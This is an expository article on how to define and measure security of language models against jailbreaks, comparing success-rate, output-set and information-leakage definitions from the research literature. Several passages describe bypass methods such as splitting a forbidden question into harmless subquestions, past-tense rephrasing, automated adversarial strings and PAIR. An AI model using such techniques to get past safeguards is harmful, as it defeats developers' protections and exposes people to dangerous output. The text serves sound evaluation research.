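# Defining security against jailbreaks of language models and comparing jailbreak methods

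## What is a jailbreak, and what does a security definition have to state?

A large language model takes a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one and adds it to the reply. A model therefore maps each prompt to a probability distribution over whole replies, and the reply the user sees is one draw from that distribution. Settings outside the user's prompt also change the distribution. The temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens, and the system prompt contains standing instructions that the company running the model places before the user's text.

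When the software draws each token at random, the same prompt under the same settings can yield a refusal on the first try and a full answer on the second. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore give each harmful prompt its own probability of success. To see how these probabilities were distributed, they sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings. The question of whether a prompt works has a yes-or-no answer only if the software always picks the most likely token, and otherwise the answer is a frequency.

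Developers want their models to withhold some outputs, such as instructions for building weapons. A safeguard is anything that prevents such output. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort safeguards by when they act. A filter can screen the prompt before it reaches the model. The developer can also write rules into the system prompt, train the model further so that it refuses, or monitor and steer its choice of tokens as it writes the reply. Another filter can then check the finished reply. A product may combine several of these safeguards, in which case an attacker faces the whole system rather than the model alone.

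A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. Published definitions differ on whether an attack must succeed to count as a jailbreak. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack through prompts "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial inputs that do bypass the safeguards. A success rate for jailbreaks makes sense only under the first definition, because under the second every jailbreak succeeds. In practice, researchers speak of a jailbreak method, meaning a procedure for turning requests into prompts that may get past the safeguards, and they count how often the method works.

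### Two neighbouring attacks

Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks by what the attacker controls. A jailbreaker is the user of the system and needs only query access, the ability to send prompts and read replies. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the user may be the victim. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further, changing its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it no longer refuses.

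What the NIST taxonomy calls "direct" prompt injection, in which users override the system prompt with their own text, can also be a jailbreak. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American research organisation's catalogue of attack techniques, also counts changes to a model's weights or safety mechanisms as jailbreaks. This wider usage makes it awkward to define security. As Rando and colleagues point out, someone who can modify both the model and its input is strictly more powerful than someone who can modify only the input, so a single guarantee against both would have to be much stronger than a guarantee against prompts alone.

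### From a request to a success rate

To see the parts of a jailbreak experiment, suppose a bookshop uses a model as a shop assistant and forbids it to reveal the endings of detective novels. A tester wants to know whether a jailbreak method can make the model reveal them. She writes 50 plain questions, each asking who the murderer is in a different novel. These questions, which state what the attacker wants answered, are the base requests. The method rewrites each one into a new prompt, the model replies, and a person or an automated judge decides whether the reply reveals the ending.

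Xu and colleagues put these steps into symbols. A transformation T turns the harmful prompt into a jailbreak prompt, P_j = T(P_harm). The model returns a reply, R = M(P_j), and a function Judge(R, P_harm) then returns true or false. The judge compares the reply with the base request rather than with P_j, because the transformation may have made the original intent hard to recognise. If the transformation turns the question into a request for an invented story with an invented culprit, the model may comply fully, but the attempt still fails because the reply doesn't reveal how the real novel ends.

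The word "judge" can refer to two things. One is the success criterion, the rule an ideal adjudicator would use to decide which replies count. For the bookshop, the rule might be that a reader of the reply would know who the murderer is. The other is the judge proper, which stands in for that adjudicator in the experiment and may be a person, a word list, a trained classifier or a second language model. If the tester searched each reply for the murderer's name, she would miss "it was the doctor" and wrongly count a reply that lists all the suspects. Chouldechova and colleagues insist on the distinction because the experimenter wants to know which replies meet the criterion but can observe only the judge's verdicts. They also warn that a criterion can be exact and have no bearing on safety, as would a rule that a reply is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

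If the judge records a success on 12 of the 50 requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12/50, or 24%. The denominator counts base requests, not messages, so a tester who sends a thousand messages and succeeds on 12 of the 50 requests also reports 24%. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because the figure is the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. If the tester draws one reply per request, the result is a one-shot rate. If she draws K replies and counts the request as a success when at least one succeeds, it is a best-of-K rate.

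The 24% covers only 50 novels and the replies drawn in one afternoon. The tester usually wants to know the rate for the shop's whole stock, including replies that the model has not yet given. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand, and the measured rate is an estimate of it. For the one-shot rate, the estimand is the probability that a single reply to a request picked at random from all the requests of interest meets the success criterion.

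### What a security definition contains

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how one method did in one test. A security claim also covers methods that nobody has tried yet, so it has to be stated differently. In their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell reduce definitions of security to a common form, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The power covers what the attacker may do and how much computation they can use, and the break is what counts as a win. A full definition also sets a tolerated probability of winning, because an attacker can always guess and will sometimes guess right. Security researchers call the description of the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources the threat model.

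This form deliberately omits the attacker's strategy. Katz and Lindell are willing to make assumptions about what an adversary can do, but not about how the adversary will use those abilities, because past attempts to foresee strategies have failed. A definition that follows this principle has to cover adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Resisting a fixed list of known jailbreaks, however long, is therefore not enough for security in this sense.

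Defining what counts as a break is harder than it sounds. Katz and Lindell report the answers their students give, often in the same order, when asked what secure encryption means. The first is that no attacker can find the secret key, but a scheme that ignores its key and outputs the message unencrypted would meet this definition. The second is that no attacker can recover the whole message, but a scheme could then reveal 90% of an employment contract, including the salary, and still count as secure. The third is that no attacker can determine any single character of the message, but the scheme might still leak whether the salary is above $100,000. The fourth is that no attacker can learn anything "meaningful" about the message, but nobody has defined "meaningful", and its meaning varies with the application. The accepted definition is that no attacker can learn any function of the message.

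Cryptographers make that last answer exact by means of a game. In the version in *Defining security of cryptographic primitives*, it runs as follows:

1. The scheme generates a secret key, and a fair coin toss picks a hidden bit b, either 0 or 1.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The attacker receives the encryption of m_b, that is, of whichever message the coin selected.
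4. The attacker guesses b.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers define the attacker's advantage as the probability of winning minus 1/2. The scheme is secure if every attacker within the allowed computing power has at most a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/η as the security parameter η (in effect, the length of the key) grows. In the salary example, suppose the attacker submits two contracts of the same length, one with a salary below $100,000 and one above. If the encryption leaks which side of that line the salary falls on, the attacker guesses correctly every time and has the maximum advantage of 1/2. Any other leak that a feasible attacker could exploit would also help the attacker tell some pair of messages apart, so the definition doesn't have to list which facts must stay secret.

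Image classification offers a second example, and a closer relative of jailbreaking. A classifier f assigns a label f(x) to an image x. It is robust at x, for a budget ε, if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ of size at most ε.

The attacker may add any small change δ to the image and wins if the label changes. One working perturbation is enough to refute robustness at that image. Rando and colleagues cite a common limit of 8/255 per pixel, which means the attacker may change every pixel at once, but none by more than eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale, or about 3% of the range. The limit is a proxy for visual similarity, since swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog would change the label without exposing any fault. The definition does not cover everything an attacker might do to an image. Rando and colleagues describe it as a necessary but not sufficient condition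 for robustness, and they report that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. The definition does let two research groups agree on whether a given attack succeeded.

Both definitions need a separate requirement that the system be useful, because a useless system can satisfy them. A classifier that gives every image the same label is robust everywhere, and a cipher that sends a blank page leaks nothing. Cryptographers therefore also require that the recipient can decrypt the message, and researchers on image classifiers also report accuracy on ordinary images. Similarly, a language model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, but it is useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a milder form of this failure, so a claim of security means little without a measured over-refusal rate.

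A definition can also be sound but leave out attacks that are possible in practice. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes with valid security proofs that engineers put on smart-cards, where attackers worked out the key by measuring how much power the card drew. The definition did not cover attackers who could measure power. A definition for language models that covered only single prompts would have the same weakness if real users hold long conversations.

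### The blanks for a language model

A security definition for a language model must first specify which outputs count as a successful attack. Cryptographers avoided having to define "meaningful" information by requiring that the attacker learn nothing at all about the message. We can't do the same here, because a model that isn't allowed to output anything is useless, so the definition has to separate some outputs from the rest. Even in the bookshop example, this takes work. We have to decide whether a broad hint counts, and whether a correct solution counts if it appears among four wrong ones.

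A security definition must also state which inputs the attacker may use. The image bound gives little guidance here, since harmful output is forbidden whatever the prompt resembles. Smaller choices include the attacker's level of access and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues note that query access varies, since some services let the user set the temperature or see token probabilities and others return only text. White-box attackers can inspect the model's parameters, while black-box attackers see little beyond its replies. Xu and colleagues allow both kinds, and let the black-box attacker practise on a substitute model, but they exclude fine-tuning and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Another team could reasonably choose differently, and its results would then apply to a different kind of attacker.

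The number of attempts matters because a model's replies are sampled at random. If a prompt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.95^K, which is 64% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 100. The same model can therefore look fairly safe or hopeless against the same prompt, depending on how many attempts are allowed. A security definition has to set that number, or limit it indirectly by limiting the attacker's time or money.

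Finally, the definition must specify a tolerated probability and what that probability is taken over. An ASR of 24% could come from a model that gives away each of the 50 endings about a quarter of the time, or from one that always gives away the same 12 and never the other 38. These are very different for an attacker who wants one particular ending. In the encryption game, the coin toss sets a natural baseline of 1/2, and cryptographers can reduce the attacker's advantage over that baseline by lengthening the key. Language models have no evident counterpart to either, so someone must choose the tolerated probability and justify it. A bookshop could tolerate one spoiled ending in a hundred conversations, but that rate is far too high for instructions that would help someone kill large numbers of people.

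## Why is there no accepted definition of a secure language model?

The simplest definition lets the attacker send any prompt and counts any harmful reply as a win. For example, *AISA* (2026), which proposes a defence, defines a jailbreak as any user prompt that elicits "harmful, unsafe, or policy-violating content", and counts an attack as successful if a safety evaluator labels the reply unsafe. A model would then be secure if no such prompt existed. Rando and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that definitions of this kind leave both the winning condition and the allowed inputs too vague for researchers to measure progress.

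The older notion of robustness leaves neither open. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write it as a worst case:

δ*(x) = max d_out(f(x), f(x̃)), taken over all x̃ in C(x).

Here x is the original input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d_out measures how much the model's output changes. For an image classifier, the budget ε determines C(x), and d_out records whether the label changed. For language models, researchers have not agreed on how to define either C(x) or d_out.

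### The case that the problem is ill-defined

An image classifier has one task and a fixed list of labels, so anyone can see when it mistakes a cat for a dog. A language model writes free text for an open-ended range of tasks, and its developers pursue abstract goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Rando and colleagues conclude that judging whether an attack succeeded therefore becomes subjective. They add that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would yield a useful design. Schwinn and colleagues point to replies that agree to help but then give wrong information, which are neither refusals nor clearly harmful. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, can't serve as d_out because it ignores meaning. For example, deleting "not" is a small edit, but it can turn a safety warning into dangerous advice.

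Developers also forbid different things. Schwinn and colleagues point to benchmarks that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. These models may copy text even when nobody is attacking them, and their poor scores then reflect a design choice.

Deciding which inputs to allow is no easier. Researchers had a reason to require that an altered image resemble the original, because the correct label depends on the image. They have no such reason to require that a jailbreak prompt resemble the base request, because whether a response is a bomb recipe doesn't depend on the prompt that produced it. Researchers almost always allow any text, from role-play to gibberish, and Rando and colleagues think this variety makes it difficult to define a narrow task for comparing attacks and defences.

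The bound on images also helped researchers catch faulty experiments. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always fool the classifier by substituting a different picture, so if a defence survives an unlimited attack, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't work for language models, because even unlimited attacks on them often fail without considerable manual effort. An experimenter whose attack fails therefore can't tell whether the model is strong or the attack is weak.

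Allowing every input also means counting attacks that nobody cares about. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says "please repeat" and then supplies a harmful text. If the model obeys, the naive definition counts its harmful reply as a jailbreak, but the attacker has gained nothing and the test has revealed no new weakness. The definition could instead require the reply to contain something harmful that the prompt did not. But whether a reply counts would then depend on the prompt, which complicates the claim that harmful output is forbidden regardless of input. The requirement also works for dangerous information, which the attacker already had, but not necessarily for slurs, because a company may object to its model repeating a slur as much as to its writing an original one.

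In practice, researchers let a judge decide which outputs are harmful. Xu and colleagues' formal definition, like the one in *AISA*, depends on a function whose value some evaluator has to supply. Early evaluators searched for fixed phrases, and most current ones are language models. Rando and colleagues call this circular, since harmful output ends up defined as whatever another language model labels harmful. An earlier version of their paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, points out that a developer could build the judge into the product and block every reply it labels unsafe. The product would then get a perfect safety score by definition, even if the judge missed many harmful replies.

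Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, did this with a benchmark that counted a reply as toxic if Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, gave it more than 0.5. They used the same scorer as a filter and replaced every flagged reply with an apology. The measured toxicity of five models, which had ranged from 32% to 92%, fell to zero, and their scores on a standard reading test did not change. Measured toxicity would have fallen to zero however badly the scorer recognised toxicity. When Kim and colleagues filtered with the classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to the same harmless reading test.

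The circularity objection is strongest when the judge's verdicts are the only definition of a successful jailbreak. If researchers state a separate success criterion and check the verdicts against it, the judge becomes a measuring tool whose errors they can find. They still have to decide what the criterion should be.

### Would a perfect judge solve the problem?

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a judge that detected jailbreaks perfectly would be "equivalent to solving the jailbreak problem itself". A developer with such a judge could run it on every reply and withhold the ones it flagged, so no harmful reply would get out and users would still receive every harmless one.

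Kim and colleagues tested how well defences work when unsafe replies can be identified perfectly. They defined a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "purple", generated 3,552 questions that invite the word, and trained three 7-billion-parameter models to avoid it. All three models avoided it every time on ordinary test questions, but at most 3.5% of the time when the researchers added strings of characters found by an automated search. Training the models on such strings protected them fully against other strings from the same search, but after a new search against the retrained models, they avoided the word less than 9% of the time. Three defences that acted on the prompt, such as paraphrasing it, also failed. Attackers who knew the defence reduced the share of safe replies to between 0% and 37.5%.

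These were small models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment does show that trained models can break a rule even when researchers can label every training example without error. A filter that searches each finished reply for "purple" never lets the word through, as follows from Boreiko and colleagues' argument. Perfect recognition of violations therefore makes it possible to secure a system by filtering its output, but it doesn't by itself show how to train a secure model. Filtering also slows the system down, and a system that generates new replies until one passes can't show the user the text as it is being written.

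Recognising harm is also harder for a filter than for a judge in an experiment. The judge in Boreiko and colleagues' definition receives both the reply and the original malicious request. A filter in a real product sees the disguised prompt instead, so *AISA* assumes a defender with no prior knowledge of the user's intent. In the bookshop, the reply "the doctor" gives away an ending only to someone who knows which question it answers. A judge that is perfect in the experiment could still fail as a filter if it can't work out what the attacker is asking.

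As Rando and colleagues point out, an attacker can also split a forbidden request into harmless-looking subquestions. Each reply may be harmless, so a filter that checks one reply at a time has nothing to block. Agents are models that plan and use software tools over many steps. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* that an agent's planning, memory and tool use can remain unsafe even when a filter has made its final reply safe. Boreiko and colleagues' equivalence therefore holds only if the judge has access to everything the attacker might gain from, including past replies and actions.

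### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues share much of this diagnosis. They think researchers have not separated the question of how a model ought to behave from the question of whether its behaviour stays stable under attack. They suggest that some studies should address only the second question, using tasks whose outcome is easy to check. A study could test one narrow kind of output, such as slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. It could also score an attack without a judge, using a number read directly from the model, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help.

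They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the user supplies a secret input. The attacker wins by making the model reveal the key, and anyone can verify a win by comparing the reply with the key. The experimenter knows that at least one winning input exists, so a failed attack must have missed a winning input. This partly restores the check that image researchers had.

Simple tasks of this kind can still be hard, as the "purple" experiment shows, but Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they lack realism. A study of one isolated model may miss weaknesses in the safeguards around it, such as filters and the monitoring of user behaviour. Image defences that did well against small perturbations failed against simple changes in colour and weather. People also discovered by hand, where automated attacks had not, that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past most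 leading models of the time. Schwinn and colleagues therefore offer the simpler tasks as a complement to work on realistic attacks. The hidden-key task also leaves out the difficulty of judging degrees of harm, because a reply either contains the key or doesn't, whereas a chemistry explanation can be slightly useful to a poisoner.

### Objections to the pessimistic view

One objection that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has become more ambitious. Researchers could have defined toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix or to small changes in a sentence, but they chose to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that an attack on an ill-defined target can be valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate. For example, it's useful to know that people can make a model produce harmful text, even if nobody can quantify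 the harm. For scientific understanding, however, they recommend formal sub-problems, and they see little hope for the broad problem if researchers can't make progress on narrow ones. They also ask authors to state whether a paper aims to show immediate harm or to advance scientific understanding.

Another objection is that jailbreaks are an easier problem than manipulated images. An image classifier should answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, whereas a language model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can convey the same knowledge in many forms, including a series of innocent answers, so this rule is hard to define and test. Some researchers hope to detect forbidden behaviour from the model's internal activity instead of its text. Rando and colleagues are sceptical, because similar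 detectors for manipulated images looked promising until newer attacks defeated them.

Companies might also do well enough by stacking safeguards until failures become rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they object that outsiders can't rigorously test complex and secret systems. This is mainly an objection to secrecy, since a company could stack its safeguards and still give outside testers full access. It isn't an argument against aiming for a low probability of failure, which cryptographers' own definitions allow.

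Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but they think researchers have barely improved security in the worst case. They report that most models still produce harmful text under attack. A single working attack is enough to refute a claim that none exists, even though evaluations might be too poor to demonstrate or rule out progress in the average case.

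### Principle or convention?

To limit which prompts a secure language model must withstand, researchers mostly need to agree on a bound. The bound on image perturbations was itself only a proxy, so they could in theory adopt one for language models too. Boreiko and colleagues propose permitting only prompts whose word sequences are not too rare in a large collection of ordinary text, with a threshold that lets through 99.9% of normal prompts. Such a bound would be useful for the same reason the image bound was. A model that is secure against every prompt must also be secure against the permitted ones, so a model that fails on permitted prompts cannot be secure against every prompt.

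On the output side, image researchers could use labels to define a successful attack, because people already agreed on what a cat looks like. There is no similar agreement about which text is harmful. Researchers can agree on a substitute, such as slurs or a hidden key, but a proof that a model never reveals its key would not show whether it explains how to make a poison. A definition that covers harmful output in general requires a decision about which outputs to forbid, and that decision can't be derived mathematically.

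Agreeing on a definition can also narrow research. Boreiko and colleagues credit the shared image bound with significant progress but say it held back work on other kinds of attack. In the 2025 version of their paper, Rando and colleagues also report that the vast majority of studies kept to the bounded problem. A narrow convention for language models could similarly draw attention away from handwritten attacks, which Rando and colleagues say still find worse failures than automated search does.

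## How have researchers defined a successful attack mathematically?

A mathematical definition of a successful attack needs a notion of harm, and researchers have introduced one in three ways. Judge-based definitions use a function that takes each reply and returns a verdict. Output-set definitions start with a set of replies assumed to be harmful and measure how likely the model is to produce one of them. Information-based definitions measure how much closer the attacker has come to knowing a forbidden answer.

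### Judge-based definitions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SELFDEFEND*, a paper that proposes a defence, write the attacker's objective as

sup Pr[Judge(R, G) = true], taken over all prompts P, where R is a random reply from M(P).

M is the model, and M(P) is its distribution of replies to the prompt P. G is the attacker's goal, which in most experiments is the base request. The judge returns true if the reply R meets that goal. Pr is the probability over the model's random choice of tokens, and sup (supremum) is in effect the highest probability the attacker can reach by varying P. If the best possible prompt about one detective novel makes the bookshop's assistant name the murderer in 30% of its replies, the value for that novel is 0.3.

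This form is common. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) contains nearly the same formula. Xu and colleagues apply the same kind of judge to a single reply, following what they describe as earlier practice. An attack success rate is an average of such judgments. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues compared, 20 evaluated attacks by that rate alone.

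The formula describes what the attacker wants. To turn it into a security definition, someone would have to set a tolerated probability of success, require that no prompt exceed it for any forbidden goal, and specify how many replies the attacker may draw.

Researchers disagree about what information the judge should be given. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the judge is given only the reply and classifies it as objectionable or not. Suppose a customer asks who the murderer is in one novel, and the assistant names the murderer in another. A judge given only the reply would count this as a success because the reply reveals an ending, but a judge that compares the reply with the base request would not. The benchmark *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) requires a jailbreak to satisfy two judge functions, one that checks whether the reply violates the safety policy and one that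 checks whether it addresses the harmful request.

Xu and colleagues define success inconsistently. They first compare the reply with the base request, but when they later define the attack success rate, they give the judge the jailbreak prompt instead. In the bookshop example, that judge could count the story with an invented culprit as a success because it satisfies the rewritten prompt.

Definitions also differ on whether they cover the model alone or the whole system. *DoubtProbe* (2026), another defence paper, counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the defence and the judge finds the reply harmful. A blocked prompt therefore counts as a failed attack, even if the model would have given a harmful reply.

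### How the judge changes the definition

The formula doesn't specify the judge, and the choice of judge changes the definition because phrase searches, language models, human readers and trained classifiers count different replies as successes. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), the judge returns 1 if the reply fulfils the malicious request and 0 if it refuses. A reply that lists every suspect neither fulfils the request nor refuses it, so the judge needs another rule for such cases.

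*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which the choice of judge reverses the verdict. Someone asks a model for an advertisement that persuades children to eat laundry detergent, and the model warns parents about the danger instead. A judge that checks for stock refusal phrases at the start of the reply finds none and counts the attack as a success.

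Davis and colleagues also ran an automated attack called I-GCG against a 7-billion-parameter model, using three small language models in turn as the judge. They asked each judge the same short question, whether the response complied with the request. The success rate was 6% with one judge, 10% with another and 88% with the third. Each judge also guided the attack's search for prompts, so the three runs produced different replies, and the figures don't show how much the judges would disagree about the same replies. But the judge has the same double role in Wang and colleagues' formula, where it determines both which replies count as successes and which prompts are best for the attacker.

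Wang and colleagues assume that their judge is accurate, but their formula contains no separate success criterion to check it against. If a judge's verdicts define success, the judges that produced the 6% and 88% figures were both right.

The judge-based definition is nevertheless the easiest to use. It works for any kind of forbidden output, and a researcher can estimate the probability for a given prompt by sampling replies and counting how many the judge marks as successful attacks. Finding the prompt that maximizes this probability is much harder, so researchers usually measure the success rate of the prompts they tried, not the supremum over all prompts.

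### Output-set definitions

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) define a jailbreak by the model's whole distribution of replies. They split each prompt into a concept c, its subject matter, and a query q, the wording around it. In their example, "tutorial on making a cake" is a concept and "Tell me how to" is a query. The attacker may replace the query, for instance with a role-play, but must keep the concept.

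For each harmful concept, Su and colleagues assume a set E_h(c) that contains all the harmful replies. The model gives each complete reply e a probability p_LM(e | q, c). A prompt is a jailbreak if these probabilities, added up over the harmful replies, reach a threshold p:

Σ p_LM(e | q, c) ≥ p, summed over all e in E_h(c).

To picture this as a region, suppose the bookshop's assistant has only three possible replies to a question about a novel: a refusal, a vague hint and the murderer's name. The probabilities of the three replies describe its behaviour. They add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for always giving one of the replies. The harmful region is the area near the "name" corner where the probability of naming the murderer is at least p. With more possible replies, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex, but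 the region is defined in the same way. A jailbreak is a prompt that puts the point inside the region.

Whoever applies the definition has to choose p. Su and colleagues call it a "predefined threshold" and advise only that it should be very small, because an attacker whose prompt succeeds with probability p needs about 1/p calls to the model, on average, to get one harmful reply. Suppose a role-play prompt makes the assistant refuse 90% of the time, hint 7% of the time and name the murderer 3% of the time. The prompt is a jailbreak if p is 1% but not if p is 5%. A threshold of 5% counts only prompts that yield a harmful reply within about 20 calls on average, while 1% also counts those that need up to about 100. The choice between them depends on how much harm a single reply could do.

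If a judge returned true for exactly the replies in E_h(c), the sum would equal the probability inside Wang and colleagues' formula. Comparing that probability with the threshold determines whether the prompt is a jailbreak, so the verdict doesn't depend on which replies happen to be sampled, as a verdict on one reply would. A prompt can be a jailbreak even if the first ten replies to it are refusals, and a prompt below the threshold isn't one even if a sampled reply happens to name the murderer.

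The definition still depends on someone deciding which replies are harmful. Su and colleagues assume that every reply is either harmful or safe, but they acknowledge that cultural, legal and social norms affect this classification in practice. Nobody can list every harmful reply to a real question, so a researcher estimating the sum would have to sample replies and ask a judge about each one. The estimate would then depend on the judge's decisions about what counts as harmful. Su and colleagues add that their framework may not fully cover conversations with several turns.

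To prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable under certain conditions, they also assume that an attacker can move the model's output distribution by at most a distance ε by changing the query. This unusual limit applies to a prompt's effect, not its wording, so we can't tell by reading a prompt whether it is within the limit.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition of the same kind. Each input has a set of impermissible outputs, and the model is secure only if it never returns one of them for any input. This removes the need to choose an acceptable probability of failure. But a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost every text a tiny probability, so without a filter it would almost certainly fail to meet this definition.

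### Searching for one likely harmful reply

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, combine a judge with a threshold. They fix the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, and ask whether at least one reply exists that the judge considers harmful and that is sufficiently likely. They can't use the same minimum probability for all replies, because the probability of any exact text shrinks exponentially with its length. Their threshold for a reply of n tokens is therefore

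τ(n) = ε · L_n,

where L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens in the replies that the model typically gives. The user chooses ε, which has a different meaning here from Su and colleagues' distance. It sets how likely a harmful reply must be compared with a typical one.

Finding such a reply proves that one exists, but a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that none does, because no one can check every possible reply. With ten candidate tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-token replies.

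Checking whether any single harmful reply is likely can give a very different result from adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies. Suppose a model responds to a prompt with the same fixed refusal half the time and with a harmful answer the other half, in one of a million equally likely wordings, and all the replies have the same length. The refusal has probability 0.5 and each harmful wording has probability 0.0000005, so L_n is about 0.25. If ε is 0.01, the threshold is 0.0025, far above the probability of any harmful wording. Lin and colleagues' test would therefore find no jailbreak, whereas Su and colleagues' definition would count the prompt as a jailbreak for any p up to 50%, because half the replies are harmful.

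### Information-based definitions

An attacker may not need any single harmful reply. As the previous section noted, they can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones and put the answers together afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues argue that even a model that never produces an impermissible output can still be misused in this way. They therefore measure the change in what the attacker believes:

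leakage = p(a* | h, q) × log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ].

Here q is the forbidden question, a* is its correct answer, and h is the record of everything the attacker asked and received. p(a* | q) is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange, and p(a* | h, q) is their confidence afterwards. If the logarithm has base 2, the information is measured in bits, and an attacker who rules out half of a list of equally likely answers has learned one bit.

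Leakage is the logarithm multiplied by the attacker's final confidence, so the same proportional increase in confidence counts for more when the attacker ends up nearly certain than when they are still guessing. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, and the logarithm is about 3.17 bits for each. Multiplying by the final confidence gives a leakage of about 2.85 bits in the first case and 0.03 bits in the second.

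When several answers are dangerous, Glukhov and colleagues add up the leakage over all of them. They exclude permissible answers so that an attacker's growing certainty about something harmless doesn't count, as it would under mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

Now suppose a novel has eight suspects and a customer thinks each is equally likely to be the murderer. The shop forbids the assistant to name the murderer but lets it discuss the characters. In three separate replies, the customer learns that the murderer is left-handed, is staying at the hotel and arrived after dark. Each fact halves the list of remaining suspects, whatever order the customer learns them in, so only the murderer fits all three. A judge reads each reply alone and checks whether it would tell a reader who the murderer is.

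| Replies received | Suspects left | Confidence in the true murderer | Bits learned | Leakage by the formula | Successes the judge records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The attack success rate is zero even though the customer has learned all three bits and knows the answer. The judge scored each reply correctly, since each one alone leaves four suspects. A judge that read all three replies together would record a success, but it would record nothing after two replies, when the customer already has an even chance of guessing correctly. The leakage measure shows that partial progress.

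The measure also accounts for what the attacker already knew. A customer who has already read the novel starts with a confidence of 1, which no reply can increase. The "please repeat" prompt that Rando and colleagues used to object to naive definitions would therefore score zero.

Glukhov and colleagues tried the measure on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. They compared an attack that splits questions with PAIR, an established method in which one language model refines jailbreak prompts for another. A filter screened every prompt and reply. On biology, the average leakage with one attacking model was 0.95 for the splitting attack and 0.43 for PAIR. With another attacking model, it was 0.59 and 0.28. The splitting attack also did better on chemistry, but the difference was not statistically significant with one of the two attacking models.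 Glukhov and colleagues point out that PAIR was at a disadvantage because it needed a clear answer to the forbidden question itself.

Multiple-choice questions suit this definition because they come with a list of possible answers, including the correct one. For an open question, someone has to decide which answers would be dangerous to know and estimate what the attacker already believes. The definition also fits poorly when the words themselves are harmful, such as slurs, which don't answer a question and so leave no belief to measure.

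### What limiting leakage costs

Glukhov and colleagues define a safe system as one that keeps the expected leakage below a limit ε, whichever k prompts the attacker sends and whichever beliefs, from a specified set, they start with. One way to meet the limit for a single prompt is to return the model's real reply with probability t and a blank one otherwise, where

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage that any single prompt could cause),

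or t = 1 if the model is already within the limit. If the most revealing question about the novel would leak 3 bits and the limit is 0.3, then t is 0.1. The assistant would answer one prompt in ten and return a blank reply to the rest. If blank replies are useless, the expected usefulness of each reply also falls to a tenth, and this applies to honest customers as well.

Several replies together can leak more information than a single reply. If the customer may ask three questions and the limit of 0.3 bits covers all of them, each reply can leak only 0.1 bits, even if the replies don't reinforce each other. The assistant would then answer about one prompt in thirty.

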